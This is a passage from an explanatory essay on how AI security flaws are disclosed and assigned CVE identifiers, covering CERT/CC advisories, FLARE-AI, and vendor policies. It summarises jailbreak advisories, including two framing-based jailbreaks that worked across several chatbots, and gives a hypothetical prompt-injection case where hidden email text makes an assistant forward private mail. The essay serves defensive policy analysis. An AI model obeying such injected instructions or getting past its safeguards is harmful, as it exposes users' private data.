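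Spring and colleagues considered how organisations might respond if flaws like this one had CVE IDs. In the bleakest case, everyone would know which systems were vulnerable and nobody could do anything about it. They call this "a bit overly dramatic", since an owner can still decide whether a system is worth the risk. They think a more measured outcome is that owners would discover they had more vulnerable systems than they realised and reconsider whether they needed them or had protected them well enough. The facilities manager can already do this with VU#425163, but only because she happened to read it.

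### Why nobody can list the affected systems

Scanners are unlikely to find vulnerable learning algorithms, as Spring and colleagues predicted. Security teams already struggle to find vulnerable software libraries in the products they buy. A common remedy is a *software bill of materials*, in which the vendor lists a product's components. Even an honest vendor's list may not include gradient descent, because training can finish before the product ships, leaving only the weights in the product.

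Vendors could state separately how they trained each model, but Spring and colleagues expect some to resist, arguing that the choice of algorithm is intellectual property. They think this argument is less likely to succeed where people have a strong legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they cite the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Without such statements from vendors, staff would have to annotate their asset lists largely by hand. This would be easier if the flaw were tied to particular published models, and harder if it depended on the data used to train or test them.

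The lack of a list of affected products also limited coordination, because CERT/CC couldn't notify each vendor individually. It could have written to every company known to train neural networks, but without a specific flaw to report or a repair to propose, the letter would have added little to the public note.

### Publication without notice

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the public hears about it after the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Spring and colleagues describe a "zero notification paradigm" in which researchers who study attacks on machine learning generally publish their results without first warning anyone who develops or uses the algorithm. By 2020, these researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on the subject in about six years.

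For a flaw in gradient descent, this probably does little harm, because there is no vendor to warn and a few months' delay would not produce a patch. The conflict arises when a paper demonstrates an attack on a widely used product. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the two sets of customs would clash, but did not predict which would prevail.

At least one prominent case since then followed the security custom. Hu, Wang and Chang reported their infrared-video attack on Windows Hello in September 2024 to Microsoft, the vendor that could repair the product, and published it only after the April 2025 update.

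Spring and colleagues also worried that official identifiers could discourage openness. Researchers who saw a CVE ID as a mark against their work might stop releasing trained models, which other people need to study and improve them. Many would also wonder why a problem they had discussed for years suddenly needed a number. This is one reason Spring and colleagues value identifiers mainly as a common point of reference for two groups that rarely talk to each other. A VU# number can serve that purpose without a CVE ID.

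### An advisory that never closes

Researchers still haven't found a general fix for the flaw described in VU#425163, so customers can't install a fix and stop thinking about it, as they can with an ordinary advisory.

This makes upkeep more important, because the note offers only advice. CERT/CC reached the note's 25th revision within three months of publication, but hasn't updated it since 4 June 2020. Testing and certification have advanced since then without making the advice wrong, but a reader in 2026 can't tell whether CERT/CC has reviewed the newer work and kept its advice or hasn't returned to the page.

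### Two notes on generative AI

CERT/CC later published notes about generative AI, and two from 2025 show different ways of handling a flaw without a conventional patch. The first, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (VU#733789), describes a jailbreak in one vendor's product that could make the chatbot give illicit or dangerous instructions. The note, written by Christopher Cullen, includes a reply from OpenAI thanking the reporter and saying it is constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks while keeping them useful. Readers at least learn which vendor is responsible for the problem and that it has been told.

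The second is VU#667211, which CERT/CC released on 25 April 2025 and revised four days later. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods, each of which gets past the safeguards of several companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. One affected eight services, and the other affected seven of those eight. Both depend on how the attacker frames the conversation and require no access to the models' code.

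Unlike the note on gradient descent, this one names the affected services and shows when CERT/CC contacted their makers.

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Overall status in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Not affected |
| Google | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
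| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | Unknown |
| X | 8 April 2025 | 17 | Unknown |

Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry in the vendor section.

A customer can't tell from the note which services have changed to prevent the jailbreak. CERT/CC reports that it received no statement from the six vendors marked "unknown", yet in the section on solutions it writes that "various affected vendors" have provided statements and altered their services. These vendors may have replied in another way, or asked CERT/CC not to publish their replies.

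DeepSeek's status is the most misleading. CERT/CC names DeepSeek's service as affected by both methods, but lists the company as "not affected" overall and for the first method, and "unknown" for the second. DeepSeek gives its reasons in a published statement. It says the model made up the confidential instructions that the chatbot seemed to reveal, so nothing leaked. It also calls the report a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability", and promises to keep improving the model's protection.

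DeepSeek therefore accepts that a jailbreak of its chatbot occurred but disputes what to call it. A customer who sees "not affected" in a security advisory would normally conclude that the product doesn't have the flaw.

CERT/CC's wording is also mixed. The overview of its *vulnerability* note concludes that the jailbreaks indicate a "systemic weakness within many popular AI systems". Both words can be right if they refer to different things. Each company can change its service so that a reported method stops working, and CERT/CC could then mark that company's entry as fixed. Language models would still tend to comply with cleverly framed requests, and someone would probably find another method.

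CERT/CC lists no CVE ID for note VU#667211. It instead uses two sub-numbers, VU#667211.1 and VU#667211.2, apparently one for each jailbreak. That numbering would count methods of attack, whereas the CVE Program counts flaws that someone can fix independently. Counting methods makes it easier to track who has responded to each one, but the list would grow with every new phrasing that works.

Unlike VU#425163, the note contains no advice for people who deploy the models, such as a company that has built a support chatbot on one of these services. Such advice could include monitoring the chatbot's replies and making sure that the chatbot has no access to anything a stranger shouldn't see.

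### Can a broader word settle the argument?

Two proposals would let people report AI problems without first deciding whether they are vulnerabilities. Both use the word *flaw*.

In the October 2024 version of their proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose extending the *model card*, a document in which a model's makers describe its intended uses and limits. The extended cards would let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its makers said it was for. An independent panel would judge disputed reports, and an automated process would help verify them.

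If the vendor's model card for the face-recognition door lists building access as a suitable use, an attacker who gets in with a doctored photograph has shown that the system doesn't do its job. If the card warns against using the system without a second check, the building's owner is at fault for ignoring the warning. Either way, an analyst can read the policy on the card instead of having to infer it. However, a vendor could also protect itself too well by listing enough exclusions to put almost any failure outside the model's scope.

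A card describes a particular model, however, so the proposal helps to classify reports about that model but offers little for a general flaw in gradient descent, which has no maker to write a card. There is also little evidence that the proposal works. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, its page about the project, AI Village describes the process as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. The group, which ran a public exercise called the Generative Red Team, also acknowledges that the process was mostly untested and says it was trying out parts of it at the second exercise.

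FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a newer project that focuses on getting a report to the right people. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to enter much the same information in several forms.

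Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only makers of frontier models with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related output, both run reward programmes that researchers must be accepted into and that forbid them to tell anyone else about their findings without express consent. If a flaw also affected the services of six other companies, those companies might never hear about it.

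FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the reporter receives guidance on which authorities to contact and can't submit the material, because even possessing it may be illegal.
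2. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only 6 fields are compulsory, although a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read. The reporter can simply download it.
4. If the reporter wants to share it, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected model and sends them the report. They can include developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC.

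The reporter does not have to choose between "weakness" and "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in much the same words as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, but extend the definition from security policies to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Their definition of "vulnerability" is less helpful because it is identical to their definition of "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that security professionals use "vulnerability" and safety engineers use "hazard".

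FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Experts from CERT/CC and a specialist AI security team then review each report and contact the affected vendors if they think it is warranted. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, says they can issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. They have to ask the same questions as before to decide whether to issue either.

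This is still an improvement, because analysts who classify flaws every day are better placed to do it than a researcher filing a first report, and a researcher who isn't sure what to call a problem no longer has a reason not to report it. McIlvenny also points out that someone who finds a flaw in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' products share it, but CERT/CC can.

Automatic routing would have suited the two jailbreaks in VU#667211, where the finder could name the affected services. It would help much less with adversarial inputs. FLARE-AI can forward a report about a named model to that model's developer, but it can't identify every door lock and car that contains a similar network. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's model, which they leave to future work. They haven't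 yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What a useful class-level advisory would contain

An advisory on a class-level flaw can't name a fixed version, but it can help people work out whether they are affected and what to do about it. The facilities manager, for example, should be able to use it to decide what to do about her door.

An advisory would first need to give the conditions of exposure: who can supply or alter the input, what an attacker has to know, how many attempts are possible, and what happens after a wrong answer. In VU#425163, CERT/CC says that an attacker must be able to interact with the system, but that the amount of interaction needed isn't always clear. Better evidence that an attack works in practice would also help. Lohn and Hoffman write that demonstrations of attacks on machine learning tend to ignore real-world difficulties,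 such as getting access, changes in lighting, noisy data and redundant sensors. They want disclosures to make a greater effort to include working exploits. For a flaw with no fix, publishing a complete exploit could help attackers more than defenders, so it may be wiser to publish the test conditions and success rates and give the exploit only to vendors who can use it.

The advisory should also list uses to avoid. It should warn against letting a classifier's answer alone unlock a door or an account when strangers can choose the classifier's input. From that warning, the manager would know to change the staff entrance and leave the car park alone. Advising against gradient descent would be less useful, because attackers can also fool models trained in other ways.

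Each mitigation needs a note of its limits and of who can apply it, since much of CERT/CC's advice is for people who train models and she isn't one of them. For adversarial inputs, the list might begin like this:

| Mitigation | Who can apply it | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Whoever trains the model | Many attacks still succeed, and most tests cover only small changes to the input |
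| Cleaning or filtering inputs | The product's developer | Unreliable against an attacker who knows about the filter |
| A second kind of evidence, such as a card or PIN | The developer or the owner | Less convenient, and an attacker may steal or guess it |
| Keeping strangers away from the input | The owner | Impossible for tools that must examine what attackers send, such as malware detectors |

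Spring and colleagues note that researchers often assume an attacker can alter an input only slightly, because this makes the mathematics manageable. On most computers, though, someone who can modify a file at all can change every part of it. A robustness figure from tests that make this assumption should therefore come with the size and kind of change it covers, as well as a date so that readers know how old the evidence is.

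Finally, the advisory should link to cases in named products, with their CVE IDs and a description of what the vendor changed. CERT/CC cites research on the Tesla attack in VU#425163 but doesn't link to any vendor's advisory. It could have included CVE-2019-8760, which Apple had fixed in Face ID the year before. The Windows Hello case would be worth adding now, since Microsoft fixed it by requiring a second kind of camera, which the maker of the door system could also do. That link should come with a caution that Hu and colleagues' basic attack used an unaltered video of the owner, so a model trained to resist small changes might have accepted it too.

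## Who decides which AI flaws get a CVE ID now?

An AI flaw gets a CVE ID only if a CNA agrees to assign one, and no single body makes that decision for all AI flaws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the 282nd CNA in the United States on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). All CNAs follow the same rules, but the rules leave much to each CNA's judgement, including whether the evidence is sufficient, whether an attack violates a security policy, and how many vulnerabilities there are.

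### How the CVE Program divides the decision

The CVE Program gives several kinds of organisation a part in assigning IDs.

| Body | Its part in the decision | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor that is a CNA | Assigns IDs for flaws in its own products | Another body may assign an ID if the vendor declines |
| A coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Assigns IDs for flaws that it coordinates | Should leave flaws to a CNA with a more specific scope |
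| A researchers' CNA | Assigns IDs for flaws that its own researchers find | The same |
| A *Root* | Supervises a group of CNAs and rules on some refusals | Depends on someone bringing the case to it |
| A CNA of last resort | Assigns IDs when a Root directs it to, or when no other CNA is suitable | May limit its effort, for example by not notifying vendors that aren't CNAs |

MITRE maintains the CWE list and is also a top-level Root and a CNA of last resort. It can therefore supervise a CNA that refuses a request and then assign the ID itself.

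The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, has a *right of first refusal*, so anyone who wants an ID must ask it first. Under a rule added in August 2026, a vendor loses this right if people can't request an ID without accepting terms that interfere with assigning it or publishing its record. Some developers run reward programmes for jailbreaks that forbid researchers to discuss their findings without consent. A vendor that accepted requests only through such a programme would probably lose its right of first refusal.

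### How one report can get two answers

Suppose a company runs an online assistant that summarises its customers' e-mail. A researcher sends a message with hidden text to her own test account. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and forwards the account's private messages to an outside address. The company is a CNA but refuses to assign an ID. The next step depends on the company's reason for refusing and on whether the flaw is already public.

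| The company's answer | Is the flaw public? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not a vulnerability" | No | The researcher has to use the dispute process |
| "This is a vulnerability, but we won't number it" | No | If the researcher works for a CNA with suitable scope, that CNA can assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do it |
| Any refusal, or no reply within 72 hours | Yes | A Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability, and if so must have another CNA assign the ID |

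The middle row is new. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, every refusal involving an unpublished flaw went to the dispute process, even when both sides agreed the flaw was real.

The case in the last row gives the researcher an awkward incentive to publish before the company fixes the assistant. If she publishes, a Root has to rule on the case, and an ID has to follow within 72 hours of the Root learning about the refusal. Waiting for the fix is safer for the company's customers, but she may then spend much longer in a dispute.

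A Root would probably find a vulnerability here because the assistant gave away private messages. In less clear cases, the answer may depend on which Root decides. Roots can give their CNAs extra guidance on what counts as a vulnerability, so that the program can adapt to different industries, technologies and legal systems. Two CNAs under different Roots could therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt injection.

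A similar disagreement seems to have occurred over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post very hostile to Anthropic, the company closed an outside report of three command injection flaws as "Informative". The flaws have CVE IDs anyway, and Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-35020* rates the severity of one at 8.4 out of 10. Anthropic was not yet a CNA when the report arrived in spring 2026, so another body probably assigned the IDs.

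To use that flaw, an attacker who already has access to the computer must change the setting for which terminal program Claude Code opens. Anthropic may have thought that anyone able to do this had little more to gain. The flaw is in ordinary code, but the two sides could have the same argument about a flaw in a model.

Assigning an ID may not end a disagreement. Anyone can dispute a record, and a CNA can mark it "disputed" and explain why. On 1 October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed records that stay in this state permanently. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let users judge. With the second approach, readers of an AI flaw's record would at least see that the vendor and the finder disagree, but a scanner that looks only for the ID would treat the record like any other.

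Several CNAs can also compete to assign an ID to the same flaw. The CVE Board has discussed a trial of "claiming dibs", in which a CNA signals that it intends to assign an ID, so that others don't duplicate its work.

### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has an AI Working Group, which is separate from the CWE group that wrote the entry on generative output. At the October 2025 meeting, the Board heard about the AI Working Group's draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The playbook is meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs.

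The draft covers issues including prompt injection and *deserialisation* bugs, which let code hidden in a model file run when a program loads it.

According to the minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA takes much the same position. The Board asked whether the playbook would work better as a white paper or a blog post, and discussed the need for precise guidance that distinguishes vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. It also broadly supported a related proposal to publish case studies on the CVE website.

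In the e-mail assistant example, the researcher's hidden text is the exploit. The weakness, covered by CWE-1427, is that the company builds its prompts in a way that lets the model treat a message as an instruction. The vulnerability is that this particular assistant can forward private mail as a result. If the guidance didn't distinguish these three terms, every new wording of the hidden text could get its own ID, or a single ID could cover every product that uses a language model.

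The CVE Program doesn't appear to have published the playbook in the year after that meeting. The minutes don't include the draft's test for prompt injection, and the remark about applications is their only mention of model behaviour.

The best available account of the group's thinking is second-hand. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, written for the security company Zafran, reports that the group formed in August 2024. Its early conclusion about prompt injection was that cases that are essentially detection bypasses generally shouldn't get an ID, but cases that produce a familiar security problem, such as exposed personal data, can. A request that slips past a chatbot's filter and gets it to write something forbidden would usually count as a detection bypass, while the e-mail assistant case could get an ID. The group's final playbook may differ.

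This distinction fits the CVE Program's current rule on imperfect detection techniques. Version 4.0's example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". A chatbot filter advertised as blocking a certain known attack would have met that description if the attack still worked. The current rule omits this example, but the exceptions it lists are also only examples, so a CNA could still consider an explicit claim. The revision history lists no rule written specifically for AI.

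The group's reported test is harder to apply when only a filter keeps an attacker from private data, because bypassing the filter also exposes the data. The exposure should probably determine whether the flaw gets a CVE ID, and the record should describe the missing access control.

### What AI developers say they will number

OpenAI (2025) published a CVE assignment policy on 20 November 2025. Under the policy, OpenAI generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to "server-side issues", meaning flaws in what runs on its own computers. A flaw also has to be exploitable and important to get an ID. The policy applies to flaws that come to light outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so flaws that its own staff find in their normal work would not qualify. Cisco and Mattermost, by contrast, have assigned CVE IDs to flaws they found themselves.

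OpenAI's policy does not cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses. OpenAI classes them as "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through other channels. Since OpenAI calls them vulnerabilities, its reason for not assigning them CVE IDs can't simply be that they are weaknesses.

OpenAI also won't assign IDs for "defense-in-depth fixes". The phrase probably refers to extra protection that a developer adds when nobody has shown an exploitable flaw. A broader reading would exclude many AI flaws, because developers often can't correct the model, so they add a check around it. Microsoft did something similar when it made Windows Hello require a colour camera, and the flaw it was addressing has an ID.

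Microsoft's policy on hosted services has changed with the CVE Program's rules. According to Microsoft Security Response Center's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), a 2019 rule allowed an ID for a cloud flaw if customers or peers had to act to resolve it. Microsoft assigned IDs when it had a specific message telling customers to act. The CVE Board approved version 4.0 of the rules in May 2024, and it took effect that August. In June 2024, Microsoft Security Response Center's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced what it called a new class of vulnerabilities, "Cloud Service CVEs". Microsoft promised to assign IDs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to do anything, as TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) reports.

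Microsoft has kept this promise in at least some cases. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* describes three IDs for flaws in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that the company found during internal testing and fixed without involving customers. Microsoft was still issuing such advisories in May 2026, according to Security Point Break (2026). A list kept by the security firm STAR Labs includes one from that month for Azure AI Foundry, a service for building AI products. The flaw, CVE-2026-35435, affected published agents, let an attacker gain extra privileges, and has a severity of 10. Microsoft clearly doesn't exclude hosted AI products, then, but the flaw's title gives no sign that the model itself misbehaved, so this isn't evidence that Microsoft would assign a CVE ID to a jailbreak.

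There is less evidence on Google and Anthropic. The University of Hong Kong's security alert *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed* credits both Microsoft and Google with openness about cloud CVEs, but doesn't specify which flaws Google would number. Callahan gives Anthropic's scope as software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" should cover a hosted model, but a scope only sets out what a CNA is allowed to number, so Anthropic could still decline particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic's published policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), concerns flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, so it doesn't show which flaws in its own products Anthropic would number.

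| Developer | Position on flaws in hosted services | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally no ID | What would justify an exception |
| Microsoft | An ID for critical flaws, even if customers need do nothing | Whether less severe flaws get one |
| Google | Seems to publish some IDs | Which flaws qualify |
| Anthropic | Services are within its scope | Which flaws in them it will number |

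Smaller products add to the inconsistency. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* records a prompt injection flaw in EmailGPT that let attackers make the service reveal its built-in instructions or provide harmful information. OpenAI's policy would exclude the same behaviour in ChatGPT on two grounds, as a jailbreak and as a server-side issue.

### Real, fixable and never numbered

Most people use the largest language models through the developer's own servers, so a policy that excludes server-side issues excludes a large share of the flaws that matter to them. Keller mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to leak personal data. He says such issues typically don't get CVE IDs because they concern the system's behaviour and not a discrete defect that someone could patch.

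That explanation is not fully convincing. GitLab, a program for managing software projects, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and problems). The flaw also concerned the system's behaviour, yet GCVE lists it as CVE-2024-3303, with three ranges of affected versions. The harm is similar to what Keller describes. An obvious difference is that customers install GitLab's versions themselves, so they can upgrade.

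OpenAI's exclusion seems to conflict with the CVE Program's technology-neutral rule, which covers cloud services as well as AI. In the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), CVE Board member Art Manion describes the rules as taking an open approach to both. OpenAI could reply that the type of technology isn't its only reason, since customers of a hosted service usually have nothing to install, and that its policy allows exceptions because it says "generally" and not "never".

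The rules also let a developer avoid a CVE ID by staying silent about a flaw. A CNA must not assign an ID for a vulnerability that nobody intends to disclose. If OpenAI fixed a data leak in ChatGPT and neither it nor the finder ever mentioned it, the leak would get no ID. The CVE Program recommends, but does not require, disclosure and an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when other people need to act or assess their risk.

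A Root has to rule on a public flaw if the vendor has documented in advance that it won't assign an ID. After publishing, a finder could argue that OpenAI's written policy is such a document and take the case to a Root without waiting 72 hours. The argument would be more likely to succeed for a leak of private data than for a jailbreak that only produced forbidden text.

Customers can have good reason to want a record even after the developer has fixed the flaw. A law firm that used the e-mail assistant from January to March, for example, can't install a patch, but it needs to know whether the flaw existed during those months so that it can check its logs and perhaps warn its clients. Security Point Break makes a similar point about cloud flaws in general, which leave defenders to audit logs, review configurations and trust the vendor's fix. A CVE record could give the dates when the flaw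 existed instead of version numbers.

Flaws without CVE IDs also distort research. Maugeri's estimate of how many CVE records concern attacks on AI can't include them, and a developer with a narrow policy for assigning IDs will look safer in such a count than one that assigns them to every critical flaw.

### Proposals to widen the system

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE Program. It argues that security teams already use CVE IDs, severity scores and the databases built on them, and would accept new standards fastest through the same system. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in what its customers' tools can track. The paper also supports the US government's plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would pass on warnings about threats to critical infrastructure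 but wouldn't number vulnerabilities.

Palo Alto Networks wants to identify harmful things, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, as well as vulnerabilities. Its claim that the CVE Program has historically excluded them is too strong, because the current rules let a CNA treat a maliciously modified product as a vulnerability and list backdoors among the examples. A legitimate model that an attacker has tampered with could therefore get an ID today. A dataset built from the start to corrupt other people's models is a better example of the gap, since the rules forbid IDs for general-purpose malicious code.

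A single CVE ID for a poisoned dataset could cover many models. When a software library has a vulnerability, advisories for products that use the library are supposed to cite the library's ID. Developers who had trained models on the poisoned data could cite the dataset's ID in the same way. This wouldn't work for adversarial inputs, because the affected models may not share any file. Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain how its standards would assign IDs to such flaws.

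CISA's earlier suggestion that AI engineers use something like CVE IDs for models has also met resistance. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* calls it a bad recommendation because CVE IDs already create a lot of noise and because AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. The objection about noise is reasonable if CNAs assign an ID to every successful prompt. The objection about non-determinism is weaker, because some ordinary flaws also appear only occasionally, for example when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and a tester can report how often an attack succeeded.

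Separate databases and lists would avoid overloading the CVE Program. Keller mentions three that organise AI risks in different ways. Until there is a common standard, he suggests that companies keep internal registers and map their entries to shared categories. The table applies each approach to a jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots, like one of the two jailbreaks in VU#667211.

| Approach | What gets an entry | The shared jailbreak |
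|---|---|---|
| Present CVE rules | A vulnerability in a product | Up to eight IDs if each service can be fixed separately, or one if there is no secure way to use the shared method |
| Palo Alto Networks' proposal | AI vulnerabilities, backdoored models and poisoned datasets | No stated rule |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | AI failures, arranged by stage of development | All eight cases could share a category |
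| OWASP's list for language models | Broad risks, such as prompt injection | One existing entry covers all eight |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | One technique could cover all eight |
| A company's internal register | The company's own exposures | One entry for each service it uses, under names that outsiders may not recognise |

The approaches that avoid duplicates group reports, much as CWE does. They can't show which of the eight companies has fixed its chatbot, so a customer would still need a record for each product. Giving each product's record its own number and linking the records to one shared category would show both the type of flaw they share and which products have been fixed. The CVE Program already does this for flaws that get an ID by mapping them to CWE.

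A new database that assigned its own ID numbers would need a way to recognise flaws that already had one. For existing records, GCVE reuses the CVE number, listing GitLab's flaw as both CVE-2024-3303 and GCVE-0-2024-3303 so that readers can see they are the same. This method doesn't work for an unnumbered flaw in a hosted model, because there is no number to copy. CNAs are supposed to ask people whether they have already requested an ID elsewhere, but the operators of an outside database have no duty to ask, and two databases could describe the same jailbreak in different words without anyone noticing.

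Some of this work may eventually happen inside the CVE Program. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has become a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and according to SecurityBrief its related CSAI Foundation is organising work on vulnerability coordination for AI agents and on gaps in the CVE system. For now, the alliance can assign CVE IDs only to flaws in its own software tools, not to flaws in another company's agent.
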